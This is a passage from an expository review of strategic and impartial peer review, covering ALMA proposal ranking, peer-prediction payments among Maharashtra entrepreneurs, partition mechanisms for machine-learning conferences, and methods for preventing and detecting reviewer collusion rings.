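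The change of reviewers did not noticeably narrow the range of science either. The top 15 per cent of proposals covered 87 per cent of the submitted keywords under both systems. This is weak evidence against the charge of conservatism, because a safe proposal and a daring one on the same topic have the same keyword. ALMA also doesn't appear to reward reviewers for agreeing, which is what worried the critics.

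ALMA started hiding applicants' identities from reviewers at the same time as it let applicants review, so Carpenter and Corvillón cannot separate the effects of the two changes. People who had applied in every cycle lost much of their advantage. Anonymity is the more likely cause, because the loss began in the last year of the panels, when ALMA stopped identifying the team leader. Proposals from East Asia ranked better once applicants did the reviewing, but the improvement began only in the second year of the new system, so neither change can explain it alone.

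### Looking for sabotage in ALMA's rankings

Carpenter and Corvillón did not test whether reviewers rank strategically, but their figures make some kinds of sabotage unlikely. If honest reviewers agreed on the order of 56.5 per cent of pairs, and one reviewer in ten reversed their ranking, agreement would fall to about 54 per cent, below what ALMA observed. Other differences between panels and applicants might hide such a fall, but widespread reversal would probably have been visible in the figures.

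A more careful lie would be hard to detect. If one reviewer in ten moved a single rival down three places, agreement would drop only from 56.5 to about 56.3 per cent, assuming that reviewers disagree about this rival as often as about other proposals. A low rank for a good proposal wouldn't look suspicious, because more than a quarter of proposals receive both the best and the worst rank.

The size of ALMA's pool limits what a reviewer can gain by lying. A reviewer's ranks affect the scores of only ten of about 1,600 proposals, so lying can raise the reviewer's own proposal by about ten places at most. In an NSF group of 25, a reviewer could in principle overtake seven of the 24 rivals. Anonymity may also help, because ALMA proposals compete mainly for their own region's share of the time, and a reviewer who doesn't know where a proposal comes from can't be sure it is a rival. But demand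 is more than seven times the time available, so a few places can still decide whether a proposal near the cut succeeds.

The statistical test for sabotage described earlier, which checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would, could be run on ALMA's records. But its guarantee against false alarms holds only when proposals are assigned at random, and ALMA matches them to reviewers' expertise. ALMA could assign a few extra proposals at random for the test. It could also compare how two groups of reviewers ranked the same proposals: those whose own proposals finished near the cutoff and those whose own proposals had no chance. If the first group consistently ranked strong proposals lower, that would be evidence of sabotage, although the groups may also differ in how well they judge. Outsiders can't run either check because the reviews are confidential.

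## Paying entrepreneurs in Maharashtra to rank one another truthfully

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked 1,345 small-business entrepreneurs in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, to rank their neighbours. They paid some of the entrepreneurs for truthful answers using peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another. The economists could check the rankings because they also gave out grants at random and then measured what people earned. Observatories can't check applicants' rankings of telescope proposals against the truth, because nobody knows what a rejected proposal would have discovered.

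An earlier working paper with the same title, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), describes the set-up in detail, and its estimates differ slightly from the published ones. Most participants were tailors, grocers, hairdressers or food sellers, and a typical business made 4,500 rupees a month. The researchers put participants in groups of about five neighbours, who visited one another 22 times a month on average. Two thirds had a relative or close friend in their group.

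At a town hall, participants sat behind privacy screens and judged whose monthly profits would rise most with a grant of 6,000 rupees (about $100). A third of the participants then received grants by lottery.

### What the neighbours knew

Nobody can observe what a grant winner would have earned without the grant, so Hussam and colleagues compared winners with losers whom their neighbours had ranked similarly. The average grant earned 9.4 per cent a month. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the published analysis, and their estimates imply these monthly gains:

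| Neighbours' ranking | Extra profit, rupees | Extra household income, rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 152 (2.5% of the grant) | −449 (−7.5%) |
| Middle third | 270 (4.5%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Top third | 1,454 (24%) | 1,812 (30%) |

According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, using the rankings to choose the winners would have more than tripled business growth. The published estimates of the improvement range from 2.6 to 3.2 times, but they are imprecise. The gap in extra profit between the top and bottom thirds is 1,302 rupees, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 210 to 2,390.

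A lender could instead predict returns from observable traits, such as education, age, household wealth and business size. The published article found these about as informative as the rankings, but Masetto and Ubfal discovered that a coding error had put the wrong predictions into the comparison. After they corrected it, the gaps between the top and bottom thirds were:

| Basis of the prediction | Gap in profit, rupees a month | Gap in income, rupees a month |
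|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' ranking | 1,302 | 2,261 |
| Observable traits | 2,248 | 4,426 |
| Both | 3,292 | 4,921 |

The traits therefore predict better than the neighbours' ranking, but adding the ranking still helps. The traits' advantage may depend on a few very large gains. When Masetto and Ubfal used logarithms, which reduce the influence of such gains, the traits alone hardly separated the top third from the bottom, but the neighbours' ranking still separated them.

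These neighbours already knew one another well. Early evidence from Ghana suggests that networking within business support programmes can create useful knowledge about peers (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026, *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*).

### Favouring family and friends

Everyone predicted the returns to a grant before hearing that rankings might affect who received one, so the researchers tested for lying with other questions, mainly about income, profits and assets. They compared the answers with what each person had said about themselves in an earlier survey. They told half of the groups that whoever ranked highest on each question would get extra lottery tickets.

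Hussam and colleagues measured accuracy by how much a person's percentile in the survey rose with their percentile in the ranking. Without stakes, accuracy for a single rater was 0.16, meaning that someone ranked ten percentiles higher was on average only 1.6 percentiles higher in the survey. With the lottery at stake, accuracy fell by 35 per cent, to 0.11. Averaging the reports in each group raised accuracy and reduced the loss from stakes to 24 per cent. If stakes had made the predictions of returns about a third less accurate, the estimated return of the top-ranked group would have fallen from 26 to 17 per cent a month.

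Raters who reported privately and without payment placed relatives 0.37 of a step higher on a five-step scale than other members of the group. They also favoured their closest peer, as identified by others in the group, by 0.22 of a step. An impartial rule would not remove the motive to favour relatives and close peers. Masetto and Ubfal found weaker evidence that women favoured relatives, though women still favoured close peers.

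Surprisingly, people did not favour family and friends more when grants were at stake. The advantage for relatives was 0.32 of a step with stakes and 0.43 without, and the advantage for close peers was 0.06 with stakes and 0.35 without. So greater nepotism can't easily explain the loss of accuracy. Raters may instead have promoted themselves or marked down rivals. Some of the apparent favouritism may have been sincere, since people may think well of their relatives.

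### What payments and publicity changed

The researchers promised some groups payments for truthful answers, and had some groups show one another their rankings after each question. The table gives the accuracy of what people reported about others, averaged within each group:

| | Nothing at stake | Grants at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Private, no payment | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Private, payment | 0.28 | 0.26 |
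| Public, no payment | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Public, payment | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Payments more than doubled accuracy when grants were at stake, adding 0.143 (standard error 0.072). Publicity added 0.165 without stakes but only 0.030 with them, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither payments nor publicity made what people said about themselves more accurate.

Payments can't have worked only by discouraging lies about grants, because they helped just as much when lying could not win anyone a grant. They also raised accuracy by about six times as much as the grant stakes had lowered it in the private, unpaid groups, although both estimates are noisy. Some participants probably thought harder about their answers.

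Payments and publicity also had a weaker effect on nepotism when grants were at stake. Without stakes, payments reduced the advantage of close peers from 0.35 to 0.08 of a step, and publicity reduced that of relatives from 0.43 to 0.03. With grants at stake, neither remedy had a statistically detectable effect on favouritism, and relatives of privately paid raters kept an advantage of about 0.25.

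Payments for the question about returns came to only 17,000 rupees in total, or about 38 rupees for each of the roughly 450 grants. An organiser might also give more weight to the raters whom their group named as best informed. They were about 50 per cent more accurate, though this difference is only marginally significant.

### How the payment rule works

The researchers used a version of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes devised in 2012. In its simplest form, each rater answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Meena's business is thriving, and forecasts what share of the others will say yes. A forecast $y$ earns the following score when the organiser compares it with another rater's answer:

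$$R(y,\text{yes}) = 2y-y^2, \qquad R(y,\text{no}) = 1-y^2.$$

If the true probability of a yes is $p$, a forecast of $y$ has an expected score of $1-p+p^2-(y-p)^2$. This is highest when $y=p$, so a rater does best by forecasting honestly.

To pay a rater called Asha, the organiser picks two others, Bina and Chand, and takes three steps:

1. Score Asha's forecast against Chand's answer.
2. Take Bina's forecast and raise it by a fixed amount $\delta$ if Asha answered yes, or lower it by $\delta$ if she answered no.
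3. Score this adjusted forecast against Chand's answer too, and pay Asha according to the sum of the two scores.

Suppose everyone knows that a fifth of businesses are thriving. A neighbour notices signs of success with probability 0.6 if a business is thriving and 0.1 if it isn't. Asha has noticed such signs at Meena's shop, which raises her estimate of the probability that it is thriving to 60 per cent. She therefore expects 40 per cent of her neighbours to say they have noticed signs too ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.1$). A bonus for agreeing with the majority, like those tried with grant applicants, would give her a reason to say she hasn't noticed any.

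Bina forecasts 40 per cent if she has noticed signs herself and 15 per cent if she hasn't. With a $\delta$ of 10 percentage points, Asha's answer has these effects:

| Has Bina noticed signs? | Bina's forecast | Adjusted if Asha says yes | Adjusted if Asha says no | Chance that Chand says yes, given what Asha and Bina saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Yes | 40% | 50% | 30% | 55% |

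In both cases, Asha's honest yes brings the forecast within five percentage points of the right number, while a no leaves it 25 percentage points away. She therefore earns $0.25^2-0.05^2=0.06$ points more by being honest. Bina's forecast didn't account for what Asha saw, and Asha earns more by moving it in the right direction.

This argument assumes that the other raters answer truthfully, that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and that raters care only about their average payment. Seeing a good sign must also make a rater expect more good reports from others. The researchers applied the rule to rankings of five people by treating each ranking as 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Meena comes first or second.

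Surveyors told participants, without explaining the formula, that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. In an earlier experiment with similar participants, Rigol and Roth (2017) found that this assurance improved accuracy about as much as a fully explained payment based on later outcomes. They also used participants' estimated beliefs to check that truthful reports earned the most.

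Explaining the formula might have made matters worse. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a different scoring rule and found that clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40 per cent. But people who answer for money every day may eventually work out which answers earn the most, whether or not anyone explains the formula.

### Agreed answers and shared mistakes

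Truthful reporting is an equilibrium under this rule, but not the only one. Suppose everyone says yes, whatever they have seen, and forecasts that everyone else will too. With the same $\delta$, each person earns 1.99 points. In the honest equilibrium, Asha expects 1.53 points and a neighbour who noticed nothing expects 1.74. If people submit full rankings, a group could agree to list everyone alphabetically. The privacy screens made such agreements difficult in Amravati, but annotators who work together for months would have more opportunity to make them.

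The rule also doesn't reward someone for breaking such an agreement. If Asha alone says no but correctly forecasts that the others will say yes, she also earns 1.99 points. Her family could therefore agree to praise Meena without losing any payment.

Raters can also make the same honest mistake. If the neighbours wrongly take fresh paint as a sign of success, the calculation in Asha's example stays the same, and the rule pays them for reporting what they mistakenly believe. An organiser needs outside evidence, such as the survey data in this experiment, to discover the error.

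### How large the payment must be

Suppose that Dev, a relative of Meena's, has noticed no signs of success. If he says yes, he loses only 0.015 of his expected 1.74 points. Suppose also that this lie raises Meena's chance of a 6,000-rupee grant by one percentage point, and that he values her money half as much as his own. The lie is worth 30 rupees to him. Deterring it would require paying him 2,000 rupees per point, or almost 3,500 rupees for one honest answer.

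An organiser could reduce this cost by choosing a larger $\delta$ or by subtracting a fixed sum from every payment, although honest raters might then sometimes owe money. Hussam and colleagues set their payments to make the incentive to rank truthfully as strong as their budget allowed.

Ranking first in the experiment was worth much less than a whole grant, which was 6,000 rupees, or about 40 days' wages. Each person started with 20 tickets and earned one more for ranking first on a question. In a group of five with one grant, a single extra ticket raises the chance of winning from 20 to 20.8 per cent, which is worth about 48 rupees. Participants didn't know how many extra tickets were on offer, so they may have imagined a larger advantage. The results don't show that 100 rupees would keep raters honest if their reports decided who received the whole grant.

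The study did not test people who label data for AI, but the same reasoning suggests that an accuracy bonus deters them from lying only if they expect a false label to lose them more of the bonus than it earns them elsewhere. If somebody secretly pays an annotator 10 rupees for each favourable label, an average bonus of 10 rupees is not enough, because a liar still collects most of it. In the example with Meena's shop, a false answer costs between 1 and 4 per cent of the expected payment. At those rates, the bonus would have to average between about 250 and 1,200 rupees per label.

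## Conference reviewing by authors with papers in the same pool

The impartial rules described so far assume that each person enters one piece of work and judges other people's. Olckers and Walsh point out that academic reviewing fits this assumption only if every author submits one paper, writes it alone and is available to review. At the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, 1,417 authors submitted 489 papers, and one person was an author on 14 of them. That person had a stake in 14 decisions, and each of their co-authors had a stake in at least one of the same decisions.

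Uneven expertise makes the problem harder. Any student on a course can mark a classmate's homework, but only a handful of researchers may be able to judge a particular proof, and some of them have probably worked with its author. A partition mechanism, which lets only people outside a group judge that group's papers, can therefore exclude the best judges.

### Splitting a conference in two

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, adapted the partition mechanism to these conditions, aiming to prevent reviewers from changing the position of any paper in which they have an interest. They call this strategyproofness, but most of the literature would call it impartiality, applied here to all of a reviewer's papers at once.

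Suppose a conference receives five papers. Ann wrote paper 1 alone and paper 2 with Bob, Bob wrote paper 3 with Cai, Dee and Eli wrote paper 4, and Fay wrote paper 5. The organiser then takes five steps:

1. Draw the conflict graph, which links each reviewer to the papers in which that reviewer has an interest.
2. Find its components, the clusters with no links between them. Ann, Bob and Cai are in one component with papers 1, 2 and 3, although Ann and Cai have never written together. Dee, Eli and paper 4 form the second, and Fay and paper 5 the third.
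3. Combine whole components into two groups of similar size. Here the first component is one group and the other two components make up the second.
4. Have each group review the other's papers. Dee, Eli and Fay rank papers 1, 2 and 3, while Ann, Bob and Cai rank papers 4 and 5.
5. Merge the two rankings at positions fixed in advance. The larger group gets positions 1, 3 and 5, and the smaller group gets 2 and 4.

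If the reviewers rank the first group's papers 2, 1, 3 and the second group's 5, 4, the final order is 2, 5, 1, 4, 3. Ann can help decide whether paper 5 beats paper 4, but her own papers come first and third however she ranks those two. The organiser has to keep each component within one group, because if papers 2 and 3 were in different groups, Bob would influence the ranking of one of his own papers whichever group he reviewed.

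Each group also needs enough reviewers to handle the other's papers. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the numbers of papers in the two groups and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the numbers of reviewers. If every paper needs $\lambda$ reviews and nobody reviews more than $\mu$ papers, the split works only if

$$\max\left\{\frac{P_1}{R_2},\ \frac{P_2}{R_1}\right\} \le \frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer takes at most six papers, each group must have at least half as many reviewers as the other group has papers.

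Nobody compares papers from different groups, so using fixed positions means assuming that both groups are equally good. At a large conference, this assumption does little harm. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes and the organiser wants the best 228 of 911 papers. If the groups are equal in size and the split is unrelated to quality, one group will by chance have about five too many of the best papers, which lose their places to weaker papers from the other group. Disagreement between reviewers affects far more decisions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has twice had two committees review the same papers. In each trial, only about half of the first committee's choices also got past the second.

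Exact Dollar Partition, which lets outsiders set each group's quota, would not improve the guess here, because with only two groups of equal size, each group always receives the same number of points.

The fixed positions would be a bigger problem in a ranking of language models. An organiser could draw a conflict graph linking annotators to the models they have a stake in. But if every annotator had a stake in some model, nobody could compare models from different groups, and the organiser would have to decide in advance which group gets first place.

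### Which agreements the ranking respects

Ranking papers alphabetically is impartial but ignores the reviews, so Xu and colleagues also require the ranking to respect some agreements among reviewers. Their rule satisfies group unanimity, which applies when the papers can be split into two sets and every reviewer who has read papers from both ranks those from the first set higher. For any pair of papers, one from each set, that at least one reviewer has read, the final ranking must then place the paper from the first set higher.

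The organiser draws an arrow from each paper to the next one down in each reviewer's ranking. Papers form a cluster if following the arrows leads from each one to all the others. The organiser orders the clusters in the direction of the arrows and ranks the papers within each cluster by any method, such as a Borda count. If every reviewer puts one set of papers above another, no arrow leads from the lower set to the higher one, so no cluster contains papers from both.

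This guarantee is modest, because one reviewer who disagrees about one pair of papers can remove it. Reviewers disagree so often that most papers in each half of a real conference would probably end up in one large cluster, where the guarantee has no effect.

Pairwise unanimity is stronger. It applies the earlier unanimity condition only to the people who have read both papers, so X must finish above Y if they all prefer X. Xu and colleagues proved that no rule can always satisfy this under the usual way conferences assign papers, even if the organiser doesn't care about strategic reviewing. Suppose one reviewer reads X and Y and prefers X, another reads Y and Z and prefers Y, and a third reads Z and X and prefers Z. The rule would have to put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which no ranking can do.

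The same contradiction can arise whenever papers form a loop in which each paper shares a reviewer with the next but no reviewer has read them all. To avoid these loops, an organiser would have to give many reviewers the same set of papers. With 911 papers and six per reviewer, there could be at most 182 different sets, and any two different sets could have at most one paper in common. Conferences can hardly match papers to reviewers' specialities under these restrictions.

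If every reviewer reads every paper, as at a small workshop, the Borda count satisfies pairwise unanimity. But Xu and colleagues proved that in this setting no rule can combine pairwise unanimity with even a very weak form of impartiality, which requires only that each reviewer be unable to affect the position of at least one paper. They also suspect that group unanimity and impartiality conflict whenever chains of shared reviewers connect all the papers, but they have proved this only for a simple case with three reviewers.

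### One large component

If one component contained most of the authors and papers, the few reviewers outside it might not be able to review all of its papers. Xu and colleagues checked the ICLR 2017 submissions for this problem, treating every author as a reviewer because they didn't know who had reviewed. They found 253 components. The largest contained 371 authors and 133 papers, about a quarter of each, and the next largest had only 20 papers. The conference could therefore have been split into two similar halves.

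A component of 133 papers can still cause trouble, because many of the best reviewers for those papers are probably in the same component. Xu and colleagues suggest excluding the authors with the most papers from reviewing, which removes many links at once. Their papers stay in the competition. The effect on the largest component was dramatic:

| Authors excluded from reviewing | Authors left in the largest component | Papers in the largest component |
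|---|---|---|
| 0 | 371 | 133 |
| 5 | 313 | 114 |
| 20 | 205 | 74 |
| 50 | 55 | 18 |
| 100 | 28 | 8 |

Excluding 50 people, or 3.5 per cent of the authors, shrinks the component by 86 per cent. But the most prolific authors are probably among the more experienced reviewers.

The test counted only authorship as a conflict. Conferences also recognise conflicts between people at the same institution and between supervisors and their students. If the organiser added these links, a single university could join dozens of components. Without them, an author could still mark down papers that compete with a close colleague's.

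Components may also merge as a conference grows. ICLR received 911 papers in 2018, and the largest component grew slightly faster than the conference, to 274 papers and 757 of the 2,428 authors. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and today's conferences are many times larger.

### The price in expertise

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, asked how much expertise a conference loses by splitting its reviewers. Conferences commonly give each reviewer and paper a similarity score between 0 and 1, for instance by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's publications, and then choose the assignment with the highest total. The price of the partition is the share of this total that it loses:

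$$\text{price} = 1 - \frac{\text{best total similarity that respects the partition}}{\text{best total similarity without a partition}}.$$

A random split into two equal groups loses at most half of the ideal assignment on average, because a reviewer and a paper matched in that assignment land in different groups slightly more than half the time. A better-chosen split can keep more, but not always much more. Suppose Ann can judge only Bob's paper, Bob only Cai's, and Cai only Ann's. Any split into two groups puts two of them together and rules out the match between them, so at most two of the three good matches are possible.

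If each person writes one paper and reviews $k$ others, then by the same argument no method of splitting people into two groups can always keep more than $(k+1)/(2k+1)$ of the similarity. This limit is two thirds when each person reviews one paper and four sevenths (57 per cent) when each reviews three.

Dhull and colleagues reach this limit by starting from the ideal assignment and giving each person one of $2k+2$ colours, so that no reviewer shares a colour with an author whose paper they review and the colours are about equally common. They then try every way of dividing the colours into two equal sets and keep the division that preserves the most similarity. A random division separates any two colours with probability $(k+1)/(2k+1)$, so the best one preserves at least that share of the ideal assignment's similarity.

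An organiser who accepts more groups need not lose any expertise. If each of the $2k+1$ colours is its own group, every match in the ideal assignment is already between different groups. Three reviews per paper would require seven groups, and the organiser would have to guess how they compare. In the example with 911 papers and perfect reviewers, about 13 of the best 228 papers would be rejected, instead of five.

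These guarantees apply only when everyone has exactly one paper. For real authorship, Dhull and colleagues designed a method without a guarantee and tried it on the ICLR 2018 submissions, with three reviews per paper and at most six per reviewer. Xu and colleagues had tested their own split on the same data:

| How the components were split | Similarity lost |
|---|---|
| Half of the components chosen at random | 16.8% |
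| Dhull and colleagues' method | 11.7% |
| The same, without the 53 most prolific reviewers | 8.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 11.4% |

The 53 excluded reviewers had each written more than three papers. Excluding them also reduced the difference in size between the two groups from 109 papers to one. The groups had similar proportions of accepted papers both before and after the exclusion.

Xu and colleagues found that randomly dividing everyone into equal halves, regardless of authorship, lost about as much similarity as their own split. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from halving the choice of reviewers rather than from separating authors from people in their own circle.

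Neither study measured the accuracy of reviews, so an 11 per cent loss of similarity can't be read as an 11 per cent loss of accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' data, the average similarity between a reviewer and an assigned paper fell from 0.088 to 0.078, while a random reviewer and paper averaged about 0.03. The partition therefore lost about a sixth of what matching by expertise had gained over random assignment. Some papers can fare much worse than the average. Dhull and colleagues constructed cases in which every paper could have had an expert reviewer without the partition, but any split into two groups leaves some paper with none.

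Dividing a conference may do less harm now that conferences are larger. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, against 9,122 in 2021, and submissions to ICLR 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, Arbuzov and colleagues report. Half of NeurIPS 2026 would still be larger than all of NeurIPS 2021. Whether NeurIPS 2026 could be split that evenly depends on how far its components have merged.

### Reviewing as a condition of submitting

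As submissions have grown, conferences have made reviewing a duty for authors. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires every paper to nominate a qualified author as a reviewer. ICML says its 2026 rules also require people who submit four or more papers to serve as reviewers, as area chairs (who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers) or in another organising role. If they neglect their duties, ICML may reject all their papers without review.

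ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 contain similar duties and new limits:

| Who or what | Rule |
|---|---|
| Author of three or more papers | Must review at least six papers |
| Paper with a qualified author | One author must register to review at least three papers |
| Paper without a qualified author | Exempt from this duty, but each author may have only one such paper |
| Any author | May appear on at most 20 papers |

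To qualify as a reviewer, an author needs at least one paper accepted at a listed venue, such as ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML. If authors exceed a paper limit, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone complies. The computer vision conference CVPR has capped papers at 25 per author for 2027.

ICLR's programme chairs say they want to save scarce reviewers for work that is likely to matter. About 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no author among the reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded the 20-paper cap in 2026, but the cap makes it harder to get round the limit on new authors by adding a qualified co-author to many papers.

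These rules strengthen the motive for sabotage in two ways. They fill the reviewing pool with people whose own papers are competing, including some who might not have volunteered. They also make an acceptance more valuable, because a first acceptance frees a new author from the one-paper limit. A reviewer who gets a newcomer's only paper rejected may also limit how many papers that newcomer can submit next year. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reviews Gate Access* that such rules turn reviewers into the authors' competitors.

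As at ALMA, though, the pool is so large that a reviewer acting alone gains little by marking down a good paper. If that paper is rejected, any of hundreds of others near the acceptance threshold may take its place. The motive is probably stronger when an area chair compares only a few papers on the same topic.

The threat of rejection should discourage people from skipping reviews or writing careless ones, but it is less likely to stop a careful saboteur. ICLR (2026) reports that it used two detectors at its 2026 conference to find reviews written entirely by language models, and asked area chairs to consider the results when judging review quality. It also removes reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews. A saboteur who writes good reviews could pass these checks.

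ICLR publishes all reviews and eventually names every paper's authors, but the reviewers stay anonymous, so outsiders can't run the statistical test for sabotage described earlier. The organisers could run it, though matching papers to reviewers by expertise would weaken the test, as at ALMA.

### Obstacles to a partition

It is unclear whether any large conference has adopted an impartial partition. Xu and colleagues observed in 2018 that shared reviewers typically connected all the papers at a conference, which rules out reviewing two halves separately. ICLR's chairs mention neither partitions nor strategic reviewing in their explanation of the 2027 policies.

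A shortage of reviewers is one plausible obstacle to splitting a conference into halves that review each other's papers. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences on language processing, told authors that it could not reduce anyone's compulsory reviewing because it would find no volunteers to take over. If every reviewer already has a full load, each half must have exactly the reviewing capacity that the other half needs. A component with most of the papers and most of the reviewers would make this impossible unless the organiser recruited outside reviewers.

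The reviewing duties also conflict with the best way to break up large components, which is to exclude the most prolific authors from reviewing. Xu and colleagues do this, as do Dhull and colleagues, but ICLR requires everyone with three or more papers to review at least six. If these authors were excluded, the conference would lose many reviews and would reward people for submitting more papers.

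The limit on new authors could also make components larger. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that it tempts qualified researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not contribute to. Someone who becomes a gift author on papers by five unrelated groups joins those groups into one component, and under an impartial partition the groups can then no longer review one another's papers.

The partition would also need to include area chairs, since many have submitted papers themselves and they influence which papers get in. ICLR could use its own records to build the conflict graph for a recent conference and calculate how much similarity the best workable split would lose. The published estimates come from a conference with 911 papers.

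## Collusion rings and reviewers with allies

An impartial rule stops Ann from affecting her own paper's chances, but it doesn't stop her and Bob from agreeing to praise each other's papers. Both gain, even though neither one's ratings affect their own result. Raters who agree to favour one another's entries form a collusion ring.

Alon and colleagues call a rule group-strategyproof if no group of raters can lie in a way that benefits every one of them. Such a rule can hardly do better than a lottery, even if it only has to resist lies by pairs. To see why, suppose the rule must choose $k$ winners from $n$ people and nobody nominates anybody. At least two people, say Ann and Bob, then each win with probability at most $k/(n-1)$, since otherwise everyone's chances would add up to more than $k$.

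Now suppose that Ann and Bob nominate each other. If this raised both their chances, they could gain by lying together, so one of them, say Ann, must still win with probability at most $k/(n-1)$. Ann then withdraws her nomination of Bob. Her chance can't change, because the rule also has to stop her from gaining alone, but she is now the only person with a nomination. With 130 applicants and 30 places, the only applicant with any support would win at most 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent if names were drawn from a hat.

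A partition mechanism offers some protection, since an organiser can put known allies in the same group, where they can't review each other's papers. If Ann and Bob's alliance is secret, a random split into two groups still keeps them together about half the time. But when it separates them, each is twice as likely to review the other's paper, because the paper's reviewers now come from half as many people. If the organiser assigns reviewers at random, the two effects cancel out, and a paper has, on average, as many secret allies among its reviewers as it would without the split.

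### Rings at real conferences

Most large conferences let reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to review. Bids help to match papers with interested reviewers, but they also help colluders to reach one another's papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman's 2021 account, in the magazine Communications of the ACM, of colluders who hid their conflicts of interest and then bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report that investigators had found reviewers and authors in one computer science community doing much the same.

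In July 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported signs that reviewers for its 2027 conference had coordinated their bids. According to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), AAAI then introduced a rule against assigning two people each other's papers, and warned that it might ban colluders for several years or reject their papers.

Allies can get round this rule, like the similar proposal for NSF's pilot, by returning the favour later. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, simulated the rule and found that it reduced the success rate of colluding pairs' bids only from 31 to 26 per cent. In most pairs, at most one reviewer got the paper they wanted, so there was no exchange for the rule to forbid.

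### Capping the chance of a match

A broader defence limits the probability that any reviewer is assigned a particular paper. Conferences usually assign papers to maximise total similarity, and a bid can raise a reviewer's similarity score for a paper. Without this limit, a colluder who raises one score far enough is certain to get the paper.

Jecmen and colleagues proposed in 2020 to make the assignment partly random. Write $S_{rp}$ for the similarity between reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and $F_{rp}$ for the probability that $r$ receives $p$. Their method first solves

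$$\max_F \sum_{r,p} S_{rp}F_{rp} \quad\text{subject to}\quad F_{rp}\le q,$$

together with the usual limits on workload. It then draws an assignment that matches these probabilities and gives every paper the right number of reviewers. However strongly colluders bid, none of them can get a particular paper with a probability above $q$.

The cap reduces reviewers' expertise because the best reviewers for a paper don't always get it. If a paper needs three reviewers and the cap is 50 per cent, at least six people must have a chance of getting the three places. On data from ICLR 2018, this cap kept 90.8 per cent of the highest possible similarity between reviewers and papers. The loss of about 9 per cent is close to the loss from splitting the same conference into two halves. That split removes all of a reviewer's influence over their own papers, whereas the cap leaves a colluder with up to a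 50 per cent chance of being assigned an ally's paper. But the cap works whatever the reviewer's motive, including a wish to get a paper they dislike rejected, and the organiser doesn't need to know who is allied with whom.

Two allied reviewers on the same paper can outvote an honest third. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on such pairs is computationally intractable. However, the method can keep reviewers from the same institution off the same paper, and on the ICLR data it did so with similarity above 90 per cent of the maximum.

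### Looking for rings

An organiser who could identify the colluders would not have to make everyone's assignment worse. In a 2024 study, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether algorithms could detect collusion rings from reviewers' bids. They planted rings in bids from a conference with 526 papers and in a partly synthetic dataset with 2,446 papers, then ran algorithms that search for groups whose members bid unusually often on one another's papers.

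When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group flagged by the best detection algorithm had an average overlap of only 31 per cent with the real ring. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so flagging ten people, five of them colluders, would score 33 per cent. Colluders who escaped detection by every algorithm could still review up to 30 per cent of their allies' papers in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

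Rings are hard to find because honest specialists in a small field also bid on one another's work. Zhou and colleagues had this problem in a simulated conference with 18 colluders. One method found 16 of them but flagged 89 people in total. Another used only the strongest bids and flagged about four people, three of them colluders. An organiser could investigate four people but would miss most of the colluders. Other evidence, such as how well a reviewer's past work matches each paper, might help.

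Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look at the results instead of the bids. They borrow an idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, which measure a bidder's influence by working out what would have happened without that bidder. To test a suspected group $G$, they delete its members' reviews and recalculate which $w$ papers the conference would accept. The group's score is

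$$\delta_G = 100\cdot\frac{a_G-a_G'}{w},$$

where $a_G$ is the number of its papers accepted with its reviews and $a_G'$ the number accepted without them. If a conference accepts 859 papers and a group has 12 of them with its own reviews but seven without, its score is about 0.6. Two further tests measure how far the group pushed down outsiders' scores and how much reviewers disagreed about the group's papers.

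A test flags a group if the group's result is more extreme than those of nearly all random groups of the same size. Rabinovitz and colleagues added collusion to data from ICLR 2021, where the three tests together became reliable for rings of about 20 members. A pair of colluders would probably go unnoticed. False alarms stayed below 1 per cent, but the innocent groups in this check were random. Close colleagues may look like a ring because they honestly admire one another's work more than random strangers do. The tests also need an honest majority, because otherwise the colluders' behaviour would look normal.

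### Why a larger pool doesn't always help

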